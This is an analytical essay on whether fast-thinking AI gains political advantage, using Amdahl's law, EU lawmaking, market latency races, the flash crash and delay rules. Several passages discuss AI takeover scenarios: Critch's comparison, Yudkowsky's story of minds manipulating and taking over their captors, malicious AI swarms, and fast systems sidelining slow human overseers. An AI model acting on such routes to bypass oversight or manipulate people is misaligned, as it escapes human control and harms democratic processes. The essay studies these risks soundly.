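Most EU laws take much longer than this one. In the 2019–2024 term, laws that the Parliament and the Council agreed at first reading took 17 months on average, and those that went to a second reading took 39 months (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2024). The omnibus took a little over seven months, partly because legislators wanted to finish before 2 August 2026, when the existing high-risk rules were due to begin to apply (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *AI Act*, 2026). Some bills move even faster. An amendment to the EU's deforestation rules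 went from proposal to publication within a single calendar year (EUR-Lex, *Procedure 2025/0329/COD*, 2025). So political will can shorten a procedure by months, mostly by getting people to meet and vote sooner.

### Amdahl's law

The calculation above is a case of Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 to show how little extra processors help when part of a job can't use them. If *p* is the share of the total time that goes on thinking, and *s* is the speed ratio, then:

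overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

The denominator is the new duration as a share of the old one. The part that isn't thinking, 1 − *p*, takes as long as before, and the thinking shrinks from *p* to *p*/*s*.

If a bill needs 200 days and 20 per cent of that time, or 40 days, is thinking, a speed ratio of 10,000 cuts the thinking to about six minutes. The other 160 days remain, so the whole process is only 1.25 times faster. At a ratio of 11, the thinking takes 3.6 days and the bill takes 163.6. Today's fast models could therefore save nearly as much time as a machine a thousand times faster.

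| Share of time spent thinking | Speed-up at a ratio of 11 | Speed-up at a ratio of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.5 | 10 |
| 99% | 10 | 99 |

An enormous speed ratio makes a large difference only when almost the whole process is thinking. Sandberg expects that the parts of governance that can speed up are those that consist of processing information or making formal, well-defined decisions. A building permit might be an example. If checking documents against rules takes 27 of the permit's 30 days, a ratio of 11 cuts the total to about five and a half days. He thinks this will work best for routine matters that need no social or strategic intelligence, which excludes most of the work of getting a contested bill through a legislature.

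The formula also assumes that everyone who thinks during the process uses the fast AI. If only one party has it, *p* covers only the time that others spend waiting for that party. Suppose the 40 days of thinking are split equally among the Commission, the Council, the Parliament and outside advisers. A party that sped up one of those shares could save at most 10 days of the 200, a speed-up of 1.05. It might save nothing, because faster drafting doesn't help if the draft then has to wait for a fixed notice period to end.

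### Thinking time between moves

Proponents of the argument from speed can accept all of this and reply that it misses the point, because Amdahl's law concerns when a bill passes and a party mostly cares about what is in it. A party that thinks faster doesn't need to finish early, since it can prepare its next move during the days when everyone else is waiting.

The thinking time between moves is the length of the gap multiplied by the speed ratio. At a ratio of 20, a 12-hour night provides 240 hours of thought, which is ten days without a break or six 40-hour weeks. At a ratio of 10,000, one day provides about 27 years of unbroken thought, or 120 working years of 2,000 hours each. Here are some of the gaps in the omnibus, converted into working time.

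| Gap | At a ratio of 11 | At a ratio of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One 12-hour night | 3 weeks | 60 years |
| First to second Council text (5 days) | 8 months | 600 years |
| Second to third Council text (36 days) | 4.8 years | 4,320 years |
| The Parliament's position to the final deal (42 days) | 5.5 years | 5,040 years |

A good human office also uses these gaps. Ten people working ten hours a day for the five days between the first two texts would put in 500 hours, compared with the AI's 1,320. But the people would be working in parallel, whereas the AI can spend all its hours on a single chain of reasoning.

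In the omnibus, the extra preparation might have influenced the wording. The law Parliament approved narrows the definition of a "safety component", so that products whose AI functions only assist users or optimise performance don't automatically face the high-risk rules if their failure wouldn't endanger anyone. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* describes this change and gives the final vote as 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. A party that arrived in January with a well-tested definition and an answer to each government's likely objection might have shaped that definition without making the vote happen any sooner. By June, with a margin that wide, more thinking, even a century of it, would have been much less useful.

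The proponents' reply is therefore good but limited. It shifts the dispute from how long the process takes to how valuable preparation is.

### Critch's slow-motion comparison

In *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch recommends illustrating this advantage by showing people a slow-motion film of a railway platform, in which the crowd hardly seems to move. He then asks them to imagine AI systems all over the world deciding and acting 10 million times faster than people for a year, which would be 10 million years for the machines. He says people would look like plants or rocks to such systems.

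Critch had tried the comparison on about 30 people, half of whom saw the video. All of them seemed more thoughtful afterwards, and those who saw the video seemed to spend considerably longer thinking of their own ideas about what could go wrong. This was an informal impression of how persuasive the comparison is, not of whether it is accurate. One commenter calculated from the frame rates that the film probably slows the scene only about 26 times. If so, people already look almost frozen at a little over twice the speed ratio of today's fastest large models. At Critch's ratio of 10 million, one second would last 116 days.

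The comparison conveys well how much time a fast mind has to itself, but it is misleading about politics. To get its way there, the fast mind needs the people who seem frozen to it to speak, sign and vote, and they do these things at their usual speed. Several of Critch's commenters made a similar objection. One pointed out that human reaction time would slow down an AI trying to take over, because it would have to deal with people. Another asked whether the AI's actions, as well as its decisions, would be 10 million times faster.

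Suppose a party with a ratio of 10,000 enters the 42 days of trilogues and exchanges one message a day with the other side. It has about 1,150 years to think but receives only 42 replies. In the roughly 27 years between replies, it could read everything the negotiators have published, draft an answer to every plausible counter-offer, check each draft against existing law and rehearse the next meeting thousands of times. But it could only find out whether a minister's "final" position was really final by making an offer and waiting until the next day. If the minister's answer is one it never considered, most of that day's preparation is wasted, though it has another 27 years before it has to respond.

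A commenter who sided with Critch imagined a contest between two firms, or a war, in which one side gets only four days a year but has a very secure room for its discussions. The secrecy hardly seems to make up for the lost time. Four days a year is roughly what a person has against an opponent 100 times faster, so the example does show that hiding information from a fast opponent may be a weak defence. But it appears to limit the slow side's time to act as well as its time to think, whereas in a legislature both sides attend every meeting and cast every vote. A fairer example would let the slow side act all year and limit only its preparation. Its disadvantage would then be smaller, though it could still be serious.

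Another reply in the same discussion was that a fast mind could weigh each sentence, and even look things up, without its listener noticing a pause. This needs only a modest speed advantage, since a mind that thinks 20 times faster than a person gets a minute's worth of thinking in three seconds.

### The slowest participant

Sandberg observes that the slowest participant in any interaction sets the overall speed. Two people who each need three days to answer a letter will take 60 days to exchange ten letters each. If an AI that answers in one minute replaces one of them, the exchange takes 30 days and ten minutes. The AI replies 4,320 times faster than the person it replaced, but the correspondence is only twice as fast, and making the AI even faster cannot noticeably shorten it.

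Adding participants lengthens the wait. A round of talks in the Council can't end until enough governments to form a majority have decided, and some may have to consult their own parliaments or coalition partners first. A fast party may have its next reply ready within seconds, but it has to wait for the last government whose vote it needs.

Sandberg draws a less comfortable conclusion from the same point: if slow participants hold up every exchange, fast systems have an incentive to deal mostly with one another and minimise contact with people. He notes that organisations already sideline people who respond slowly. One of Critch's commenters likewise expected an advantage for AIs that can bypass humans, and for people who delegate more of their decisions. In a legislature, the advisers' AIs might settle the details of a bill overnight and give the legislators a finished text in the morning.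 The legislators would still have to vote, but the ten rounds of letters would no longer happen.

Legislators have made similar changes without AI. Trilogues let the EU's institutions strike a deal early and skip most of the formal back-and-forth between the Parliament and the Council. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Adoption of OLP acts* (2025) reports 973 of these meetings in the 2019–2024 term, with 86 per cent of proposals passing at first reading. Third readings had already disappeared in the previous term. We can't attribute the whole 22-month difference between first-reading and second-reading laws to trilogues, since the harder bills presumably go to a second reading. But the number of slow steps depends on how people organise the work, so the *p* in Amdahl's law describes the current procedure and could change if the participants reorganised it.

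### Amodei's limits on intelligence

Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* considers more broadly what limits an intelligent machine. He borrows the economic idea of marginal returns, the extra output from adding a little more of one ingredient. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots. He argues that we should likewise ask how much greater intelligence helps with a given task, and what limits progress when intelligence is plentiful. He lists five such limiting factors, mostly with science in mind, and all of them have some bearing on politics.

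Sandberg's point and the omnibus both illustrate the limit set by the speed of the outside world. Amodei includes "anything involving communicating with people" in this limit. He adds that experiments often have to be run in sequence because each builds on the last. The same applies to a party that tries out a message, waits for the polls and then revises it. Learning from elections is very slow because they happen only every four or five years.

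A lack of data can also limit what faster thinking achieves. Amodei gives the example of particle physicists, who have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. A political strategist may likewise have ten good theories of why a party lost but only one election result, and more thinking without new evidence may not show which theory is right.

Some systems are also too complex to predict far ahead. Amodei says that even an extremely powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than we can. Politics may be chaotic at times, such as when a leader resigns and dozens of rivals react to one another's announcements. But nobody has measured how chaotic politics is, and much of it is quite regular. For example, most members of most parliaments vote with their party.

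The fourth limit is human constraints, such as laws, habits and the behaviour of governments. For a bill, these include the eight-week wait, the need for a majority and officials' willingness to read what an adviser sends them. This limit depends on how the AI behaves. Amodei assumes that a well-behaved AI wouldn't want to break laws or harm people, and he treats badly behaved AI as a separate problem. A notice period therefore restrains an AI that follows the procedure or can't get around it unnoticed, but not one that can forge the result.

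Physical law, the last on his list, rarely matters in politics. A message can travel halfway round the world by optical fibre in about a tenth of a second. To a mind thinking 10,000 times faster than a person, that would feel like about 17 minutes, which is trivial compared with a three-day wait for a minister.

Amodei expects intelligence to be held back by the five limits at first and then increasingly to find ways around them, for example by helping to reform clinical trials or create new jurisdictions with less bureaucracy. A political adviser could do the same by persuading a legislature to shorten its notice periods, but the legislature would have to pass that change under the existing, slower rules.

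Some readers think that Amodei still gives the limits too much weight. In a footnote, he predicts that AI much smarter than the kind he describes would have less additional effect than people imagine, because factors other than intelligence would limit it. A critic in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* replied that nobody can confidently rule out ways to speed up or circumvent most of these bottlenecks. That is fair, but it doesn't show that such ways exist for any particular bottleneck. For politics, it seems more useful to ask who could waive each step and why they would. For example, a committee chair can often hold a meeting earlier, but nobody can bring about next year's election result today.

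### Two opposite errors

Politics doesn't automatically speed up with the AI, so 10 million years of machine history passing in a calendar year wouldn't mean 10 million years of political change. Unless people alter the procedures, that year contains the same number of parliamentary sittings as any other, and the AI gets no more chances to win a vote than its opponents do. Amodei makes the same point more generally when he says that even a country of geniuses would run into practical limits and couldn't transform the world in seconds or days.

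A slow process does not necessarily protect people against a well-prepared party. Delay gives people more chances to notice a trick, take advice and object. But if a legislature waits fourteen days to vote instead of one, each side also has fourteen times as long to prepare.

Whether that delay helps the slower side depends on how quickly the returns to thinking diminish. The bill discussed earlier offers only 80 hours of useful work. An AI with a ratio of 11 would finish that work in a little over seven hours, while a staffer working eight hours a day would need ten days. If the vote is tomorrow, the AI will have finished and the staffer will have done a tenth of the work. If the vote is in fourteen days, both will have finished, and the AI will have no advantage in preparation. If instead every doubling of thinking time improves a plan by the same amount, the delay improves both plans equally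 and the AI's lead stays the same. If each extra hour is worth as much as the last, the delay makes the AI's lead fourteen times larger.

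## When acting sooner decides the outcome

A staffer with fourteen days can finish 80 hours of work, but some political contests end much sooner. Speed can decide a contest when only one side has time to prepare a sound reply. Suppose a good human adviser needs eight hours to prepare one and an AI with a speed ratio of 20 needs 24 minutes. Although both could reply within two days and neither could within ten minutes, only the AI could meet a deadline between 24 minutes and eight hours away.

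A ratio of 10,000 would cut the AI's time to about three seconds, but this would help it further only in contests that end within 24 minutes, which are rare in politics. Sandberg describes a similar threshold in cars, where the airbag system has 15 to 30 milliseconds from the start of a crash to determine whether to inflate the bag. Electronics were fast enough by the early 1970s, and faster chips have since mostly allowed more sophisticated decisions.

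### How to recognise a race

Deadlines are the most familiar reason that acting sooner matters. A party that finds the flaw in an amendment an hour after the vote is too late to affect that vote. But any party that meets the deadline is in time, so being faster is an advantage only if the slower party misses it.

Some first moves are also hard to undo. A government can call a snap election while the opposition is still choosing a leader, and an official who publishes a secret can't make it secret again. Moving first takes the choice away from everybody else. But people usually have better information later, and Sandberg points out that an irreversible act stops them from using it.

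Finally, a rival may have to respond to each move before the next one comes. A campaign that makes a new accusation every morning can keep its opponent's staff busy answering the one from the day before.

A simple test for all of these cases is to ask how useful a better reply would be if it came a day later. A reply to a clause that a committee can still amend would be nearly as useful, but a reply to a rumour on the eve of an election might be useless.

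### Boyd's decision loop

John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, developed the best-known theory of contests in which each side keeps reacting to the other, and set it out in military briefings from the 1970s onwards. He described fighting as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. A fighter pilot sees an enemy aircraft, works out what it is doing, chooses a manoeuvre and flies it, then looks again. Boyd thought orienting, or making sense of what one sees, was the most important step because it shapes the others.

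Getting inside an opponent's loop means completing your own so quickly that the opponent responds to a situation that has already changed. If a party needs a day to answer an attack and its rival changes the subject every twelve hours, each answer comes out after the rival has moved on. Boyd expected the slower side's confusion to build up until it could no longer act coherently.

Gwern gives an extreme example in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*. A robotic hand with a high-speed camera can win every game of rock-paper-scissors by watching the human hand and choosing the winning shape just in time. The robot needs hardly any intelligence, but it must see its opponent's move before it commits to its own. If both players had to write down their choices and hand them in together, its speed would give it no advantage.

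Faster thinking shortens only part of the loop of observing, deciding and acting. Suppose a party spends two days polling, one day deciding what the results mean and what to do, and one day getting its new message out. An AI that thinks 20 times faster than people would cut the day of thinking to 72 minutes, so the loop would take about three days instead of four. In an argument on social media, the party might need five minutes to see a post, an hour to work out a reply and five minutes to approve it. The same AI would cut those 70 minutes to 13, which is fast enough to act again before most opponents can respond. An opponent can still decline to compete on speed by ignoring the posts.

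### How traders profit from microseconds

Financial markets provide the best measurements of what being first is worth. Suppose a trading firm offers to sell a share at £10.00, and news then raises its value to £10.02. The firm tries to cancel its offer while faster traders send orders to buy. If one of their orders reaches the exchange before the cancellation, its sender gets a share worth £10.02 for £10.00. Economists call this latency arbitrage.

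Ordinary market records show only the trader who won such a race. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) also identified the losers in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*. They obtained every message, including failed ones, that traders sent to the London Stock Exchange about the stocks of 350 large companies over nine weeks in 2015. Each of the 100 largest stocks had about 537 races a day. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). A person takes roughly a fifth of a second to react to anything, at least 20,000 times as long.

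The average race was worth about £2, and about a fifth of races had lost money a second later. But races accounted for about a fifth of all trading, and Aquilina and colleagues estimate that about $5 billion a year is at stake in the world's stock markets. Six firms won 82 per cent of the races. So a tiny lead can earn a lot of money if the same contest recurs often enough, and most of that money goes to a few very fast competitors.

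These profits depend on the exchange's rule of handling messages one at a time in order of arrival. Even if every trader sees the news at the same instant and has equally good equipment, somebody still comes first. An exchange could instead collect orders for a short period and process them together in an auction. If it held an auction once a second, a lead of 10 microseconds would help only when the news arrived in the last 10 microseconds of that second, or about one time in 100,000. The study estimates that auctions like this would cut investors' cost of trading at short notice by 17 per cent.

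### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, US markets fell and recovered so fast that most people could only watch. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, studies trading in a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index and quotes the regulators' account of the day.

At 2:32 p.m., a large investor began selling 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. Its program set its sales at 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. When other traders passed the contracts among themselves, volume rose, so the program sold faster. High-frequency traders and other middlemen bought some of the contracts, but together they never held more than about 6,000. By 2:45, the program had sold about 35,000, and offers to buy had fallen to less than 1 per cent of their level that morning.

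At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Traders could still enter and cancel orders, but no trade could go through until an auction set a new opening price. When trading resumed, the price steadied, then began to rise. The damage continued elsewhere. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from the securities' starting prices. By 3:08, most prices were back to normal, and the episode had lasted about half an hour (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017, *‘Flash Crash’*).

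The pause probably helped by breaking the feedback and letting offers to buy build up. People often say that it gave humans time to think, but nobody can review a market in five seconds.

US regulators have since introduced longer pauses. If the best offers for a stock reach the edge of a permitted price range, traders have 15 seconds to clear them. If they don't, trading in that stock stops for five minutes. For most large companies, the range is 5 per cent either side of the recent average price. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) lists 97,195 of these 15-second periods and 10,763 five-minute pauses, so about nine in ten of the periods ended without a pause.

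Such safeguards, known as circuit breakers, also have drawbacks. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market with a rule that halts all trading after a large fall. In the model, prices become much more volatile as the market nears the trigger, which makes a halt more likely. The paper also finds support for this "magnet effect" in market data. China tried market-wide halts in January 2016, and *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that they failed to stabilise prices and made the market take longer to reach the right ones.

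### What carries over to politics

In politics, as in markets, the advantage of being first depends on the procedure. A consultation with a closing date works much like the batch auction, because a comment sent on the first day has no formal advantage over one sent on the last. An office that grants permits in order of application works more like the London exchange. Reformers can therefore reduce the advantage of speed in some cases by changing the procedure, without slowing anyone's thinking.

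Automatic reactions to false signals could also spread in politics. Sandberg describes how oil prices jumped in 2013 after the Israeli military tweeted about the Yom Kippur War, which had happened 40 years earlier. Trading programs apparently treated the tweet as current news. Double-checking would have been too slow, and once prices were moving, even a trader who knew the truth had reason to follow them. Party offices that let software answer one another's statements could make the same mistake, and each might have to keep responding to a story it knew was false.

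The comparison also fails in other ways. A trading program can buy and sell without asking anyone, whereas a political adviser usually has to persuade an official to act. Traders repeat the same small contest hundreds of times a day, while a party may fight only one election in four years. An exchange can also stop all trading in a contract, and after the flash crash the exchanges cancelled the trades made at the most absurd prices. But nobody can pause a whole political argument or cancel the votes of people who believed a rumour.

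### The gap between systems and their overseers

Sandberg worries about fast computers mainly because their overseers stay slow. He calls the difference in speed between a system and the means of controlling it a "cybernetic gap". Overseers keep a system stable if they react quickly enough, but may make it worse if they fall behind. Similarly, if a helmsman reacts to where a boat was a minute ago, each correction comes too late, and the boat swings further from side to side.

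Suppose an AI decides 100 benefit claims an hour and a committee examines its work once a week. A fault that appears just after one meeting can affect 16,800 decisions before the next. If a new system decides ten times as fast and the committee still meets weekly, the fault can affect 168,000 decisions between meetings, so the committee can prevent less of the harm.

There is also an "ethical gap" between the speed of computation and the time people need to decide what they want it to do. In Sandberg's example, faster equipment makes a drone pilot the slowest part of the system, so the pilot is under pressure to decide quickly, though acting responsibly takes time. The pilot then gets blamed both for being slow and for making bad decisions.

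Overseers can add automatic safeguards, but somebody has to decide in advance what will trigger them. Sandberg warns that circuit breakers stop the events their designers described and may let anything else through, which creates a false sense of security. For example, a legislature that requires two months' notice for constitutional amendments gets no warning if somebody achieves the same effect through an ordinary bill.

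Another remedy is to give more authority to people close to the event. An empire whose army takes three months to arrive can't put down a province that fortifies itself in one month, so it gives local governors power to act at once. But a governor with that power can also rebel. Democracies face much the same choice when events move faster, and they have usually given more power to the executive.

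### Why speed favours the executive

In Federalist No. 70, a 1788 essay supporting the US Constitution, Alexander Hamilton argued for a single president because one person acts with more "decision, activity, secrecy, and dispatch" than a group. He wanted this speed in the executive, above all in war, but he thought that quick decisions in a legislature more often did harm than good. He wrote that disagreement among legislators slows down some good plans but also encourages deliberation and checks the majority's excesses.

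In *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004), the political theorist William Scheuerman argued that the division of labour between legislatures, courts and executives depends on how fast society changes. Traditional constitutional thought expected legislatures to make general rules for the future, courts to judge past events and executives to deal with the present. As technology and economic life speed up, laws go out of date sooner and more problems look urgent. Legislatures then hand broad powers to the executive.

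Fast AI could strengthen this tendency even if both branches had the same system. Suppose thinking takes 80 per cent of the time a president needs to decide but only 20 per cent of the time a legislature needs, because its members also have to agree. If AI did the thinking 20 times as fast, then by Amdahl's law the president would decide about 4.2 times as fast and the legislature only 1.2 times. These percentages are illustrative, but the difference would arise wherever one person can decide alone.

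It is less clear that acting quickly helps an executive get what it wants. In 1984, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera argued that Europe's leaders in 1914 had greatly overestimated the advantage of attacking first. That belief led them to mobilise quickly and left diplomats little time, and the war that followed favoured defenders. On this account, rivals can end up racing each other because both wrongly believe that whoever acts first will gain an advantage.

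Waiting seems to have helped in the Cuban missile crisis. President Kennedy saw photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba on 16 October 1962 and announced a naval blockade six days later. Many of his advisers had at first favoured an air strike. Kennedy later said they would probably have chosen less prudently if they had been forced to act within the first 24 hours.

### Machine speed in government and campaigns

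Governments have begun to use AI to work faster. In January 2026, the news organisation ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with Google's Gemini model. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told staff that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that a rule should go from idea to White House review in 30 days. Drafting complex rules can take months or years. According to meeting notes, Zerzan said the department was "flooding the zone" and wanted rules that were "good enough".

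Those times were targets, and the department had done less in practice. At a demonstration in December, Gemini produced what looked like a notice of a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that the text of the regulation itself was missing. Another said the department had used AI to draft one aviation rule, which was still unpublished. Staff worried that mistakes could lead to lawsuits, injuries and deaths. The department had also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, so fewer people were left to check the drafts.

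Quick drafting could still create races where none existed. A group with five lawyers can probably answer one proposed rule in a 60-day comment period. If each answer takes one lawyer two weeks, the group can answer about 20. If the department proposes 100 rules at once, most will go unanswered, even though the deadline hasn't changed. The department would need only the capacity to draft many rules in parallel.

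The public can flood an agency with comments in return. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 proposal about internet regulation were fake. One college student submitted 7.7 million of them using simple software. In 2019, another student, Max Weiss, used an early language model to write 1,001 comments on a Medicaid proposal from Idaho, more than half of the total. People who tried to distinguish his generated comments from human ones did no better than chance. Both cases predate today's models, so they show that flooding is possible but not how common it has become.

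Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, including Bostrom, give the most detailed warning about campaigns in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025), which *Science* published in 2026. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled accounts that keep the same identities over time, pursue a shared goal while varying their wording, adapt to people's reactions in real time and need little human supervision. A swarm can also work across several platforms.

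The cases Schroeder and colleagues document fall well short of such a swarm. They cite deepfakes in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, and a pro-Kremlin network that copies articles across hundreds of websites, apparently so that AI developers will collect them as training data. They also cite Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, which people ran by hand. One per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content, and researchers found no effect on opinions or turnout.

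The paper's other claims are predictions, stated conditionally. One adversary might run thousands of personas and test messages far faster than people can. A swarm might harass a politician out of public life before anyone works out that the critics are machines. Acting sooner would decide the outcome in that case, because exposing the swarm a month later might not bring the politician back.

The authors suggest that AI agents could run thousands of experiments an hour, but how quickly people read the messages would limit what the agents could learn about small effects. Suppose 2 per cent of readers click on a message, and the operator wants to detect a rise to 2.2 per cent. By the usual statistical rule, each of the two versions being compared needs about 80,000 readers. Running a thousand such tests an hour would therefore take about 160 million readings. The agents could detect large effects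 much sooner, because those tests need fewer readers.

### Ten minutes in a crisis

Suppose a leader learns of a possible missile attack and has ten minutes to respond. An AI adviser that thinks 20 times as fast as a person could do 200 minutes' worth of thinking in that time. In practice it would get less. If the first reports take two minutes to arrive, the leader needs two minutes to hear the advice, and the order takes one minute to send, the adviser has only five minutes, enough for 100 minutes' worth of thinking. Even the full 200 minutes would leave many questions unanswered.

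| Question | What 200 minutes of thought can supply | What has to come from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Is the alarm real? | Innocent explanations, each checked against the reports so far | A reading from a second sensor |
| What does the other side want? | Likely motives, based on its past conduct | An answer on the telephone |
| What are the options? | Several plans, with the likely response to each | Confirmation that the forces are ready |
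| Who has to agree? | Draft orders and messages to allies | The consent of ministers and allies |

In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. An AI could have reached that conclusion in seconds. But to be sure, it would have had to wait several minutes, as Petrov did, to see whether ground radar picked up any missiles.

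The AI's most useful advice may be to take a step the leader can reverse. Putting crews on alert, for example, preserves the option to fire. Plans written beforehand also help. Sandberg notes that people can start prepared actions quickly even when they have no time to deliberate.

### What delay rules change, and what they cost

If the leader in the example must wait an hour before ordering an attack, the AI gets 20 hours of thought instead of 200 minutes. Its lead over human advisers grows, but the AI's opponents and colleagues also get time for another sensor reading, a telephone call and a meeting, which thinking could not replace. A delay rule is therefore most useful when a decision lacks information or consent.

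The rule could also be disastrous if the missiles are real. Sandberg puts the flight time at about 30 minutes between Moscow and Washington and only 5 between Islamabad and Delhi, and neither leaves time for an hour's consultation. Nuclear states have partly avoided this problem by putting missiles on submarines that would survive a first strike, so their leaders can wait before responding. Removing the deadline this way is safer than trying to think faster to meet it.

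Legislatures have more room for delay. In the example of the eight-hour reply, a rule that nobody may vote within 24 hours of seeing a text gives the human adviser time to finish too, but it also delays every good measure by a day. Most such rules also have an exception for emergencies, so a party that benefits from haste has a reason to call its measures urgent.

A quorum, the minimum number of members who must be present, prevents a few quick people from acting while the rest are away. An AI adviser can't count toward the quorum, however fast it thinks. But a quorum also lets a minority stop business by leaving. In August 2025, Democrats in the Texas House left the state to block a new map of congressional districts. They delayed it for about two weeks, and the House passed it after enough of them returned.

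Cooling-off periods make people decide twice. Sweden's parliament, for example, normally has to pass a constitutional amendment both before and after a general election. A sudden panic or a clever campaign is unlikely to last that long, and voters can replace the members who gave in to it. But such a rule also means that mistakes in the constitution take longer to fix. People may also rush to act before a waiting period begins, just as traders become more nervous when a market nears its circuit breaker. Builders, for instance, may hurry to start work before a planning ban takes effect.

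Some rules let an executive act at once but limit how long its decision stands. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a US president who sends forces into hostilities must report to Congress within 48 hours and withdraw them after 60 days, with a possible 30-day extension, unless Congress approves. This preserves the speed Hamilton wanted in an executive and gives the legislature time to decide. It works poorly when the first move can't be undone, since Congress can end a deployment but not a war that the deployment started. Presidents have also disputed when the 60 days begin and whether the law binds them.

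## What extra thinking is worth without new information

A rule that makes a legislature wait gives a fast adviser more hours to think, but those hours are useful only if the adviser can still work something out from the information it has. Chess players can see everything they need on the board, so a player who thinks for longer can keep finding better moves. In a coalition negotiation, the decisive fact may be a promise that two people made over dinner, which more thinking may not reveal. The third premise of the argument from speed is that the AI has enough information to think about, and writers disagree widely about how much is enough.

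### A civilisation watching a very slow film

In 2008, Yudkowsky published *That Alien Message*, a short story written to show how much a fast mind could learn from very little. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to change brightness, one every second. Each becomes exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer, so scientists record the changes as a string of ones and zeros. The changes stop after about seven weeks and 4,194,304 bits. The string nearly repeats every 16,384 bits, which suggests that it encodes the rows of a picture.

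The second picture comes ten years later. By then physicists have two leading theories to explain the first picture, and the opening 128 bits of the second are enough to discredit one of them. The remaining theory treats the pictures as flat projections of objects in a five-dimensional space. Physicists have to make a major correction to its equations after the third picture, but the fifth, sixth and seventh look almost exactly as predicted. Over the following millennia, people work out that the senders are not very intelligent and are running our universe as a simulation. They study the senders' psychology, persuade them to grant internet access and take over their world. This takes three days for the senders and half a billion years for the humans.

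Those figures imply a speed ratio of about 60 billion, which is 6,000 times the ratio of 10 million that Critch asks people to imagine. The ten years between pictures are about five thousandths of a second for the senders, so the humans are watching what the senders would consider an ordinary high-speed video. An AI with a ratio of 11 that watches a film at 25 frames a second gets less than half a second's thought per frame. In the story, the fast side also has a whole planet of researchers who are cleverer than their captors, so it illustrates speed, numbers and quality together.

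Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in his evidence. A superintelligence with a webcam, he writes, would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of video of a falling apple. He accepts that there is a theoretical limit, because each new bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. But twenty bits, used perfectly, could pick out one possibility in a million, and a single page of a newspaper contains thousands of bits. He thinks people hear that a limit exists and wrongly assume it is close to what humans already achieve.

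He mentions two more conditions, which matter more in politics. A repetitive message conveys no more than its compressed version, and a bit conveys nothing about a quantity it isn't correlated with. Suppose an adviser thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that two party leaders have a secret pact. It finds a clue, such as a softened speech, that is twice as likely if the pact exists. The odds move from 1:1 to 2:1, a probability of 67 per cent, and thinking longer about the same speech won't move them further. Seven independent clues of that strength would give odds of 128:1, or over 99 per cent. A fast reader might well find seven clues that a busy person would miss. But if all seven come from one journalist's guess, they count as one clue, and the probability stays at 67 per cent.

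### Two apples and a breeze

The computational physicist who writes as titotal answered Yudkowsky's claim about the apple in detail, arguing that a superintelligence would learn a great deal from the first few frames but that the returns would then diminish fast. From two frames in which the apple turns slightly, it could infer that the red patch is an object in three-dimensional space, and from a third it could study how motion changes over time. Once it had seen from twenty frames that the apple accelerates steadily, a twenty-first would add hardly anything.

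More frames would not show why the apple accelerates. In Newton's theory all masses attract each other, but the force between two apples half a metre apart is only a few trillionths of a newton. A gentle breeze pushes an apple billions of times harder, and the air may also push the two apples together. On film they fall side by side with no visible attraction, which is, if anything, evidence against his theory. To explain the fall by gravity, the AI would have to suppose an unseen object some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in view, with its centre millions of times farther away. Simpler explanations fit the film equally well, such as that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship.

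Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between ordinary objects in the 1790s, but he needed heavy lead balls, a delicate balance and a closed room to keep out draughts. In a post, titotal concludes that an AI could deduce the laws of physics far faster than people did if it had the same experimental results, but could not do it without them. The post asks readers to study pictures of an apple and of grass, which turn out to be computer-generated and were made without general relativity or Newtonian gravity.

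Yudkowsky and titotal are partly arguing about different claims. Yudkowsky claimed only that general relativity would be one of the hypotheses the AI was considering, whereas titotal disputes the stronger claim that the AI would have good reason to believe the theory. A strategist needs to do more than consider a hypothesis and must have good reason to believe it. A fast mind can easily list every possible explanation for a minister's silence, but the list is of little use until other evidence favours one explanation over the rest.

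An early commenter on the blog Overcoming Bias made a similar point about manipulation. The commenter thought that even if a captive mind could work out its captors' planet and some of their biology, the captors could still have any of a wide range of psychologies, which would call for very different ways of manipulating them. An AI adviser in a real parliament has a large advantage over that captive because it has read an enormous amount of what people have written. titotal also grants that no real AI would be as short of data as the one with two pictures.

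### Thinkism

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued the opposite in the same year as Yudkowsky's story. *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on his blog The Technium, uses the word for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. Kelly imagines that an AI smarter than any human appears on 12 February 2045, and says "not much" would happen the next day. He argues that no intelligence could discover how cells age just by reading all the existing research, because the research doesn't contain the answer. Somebody would have to run more experiments, and those on living things take months or years. He also argues that without a particle collider, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles.

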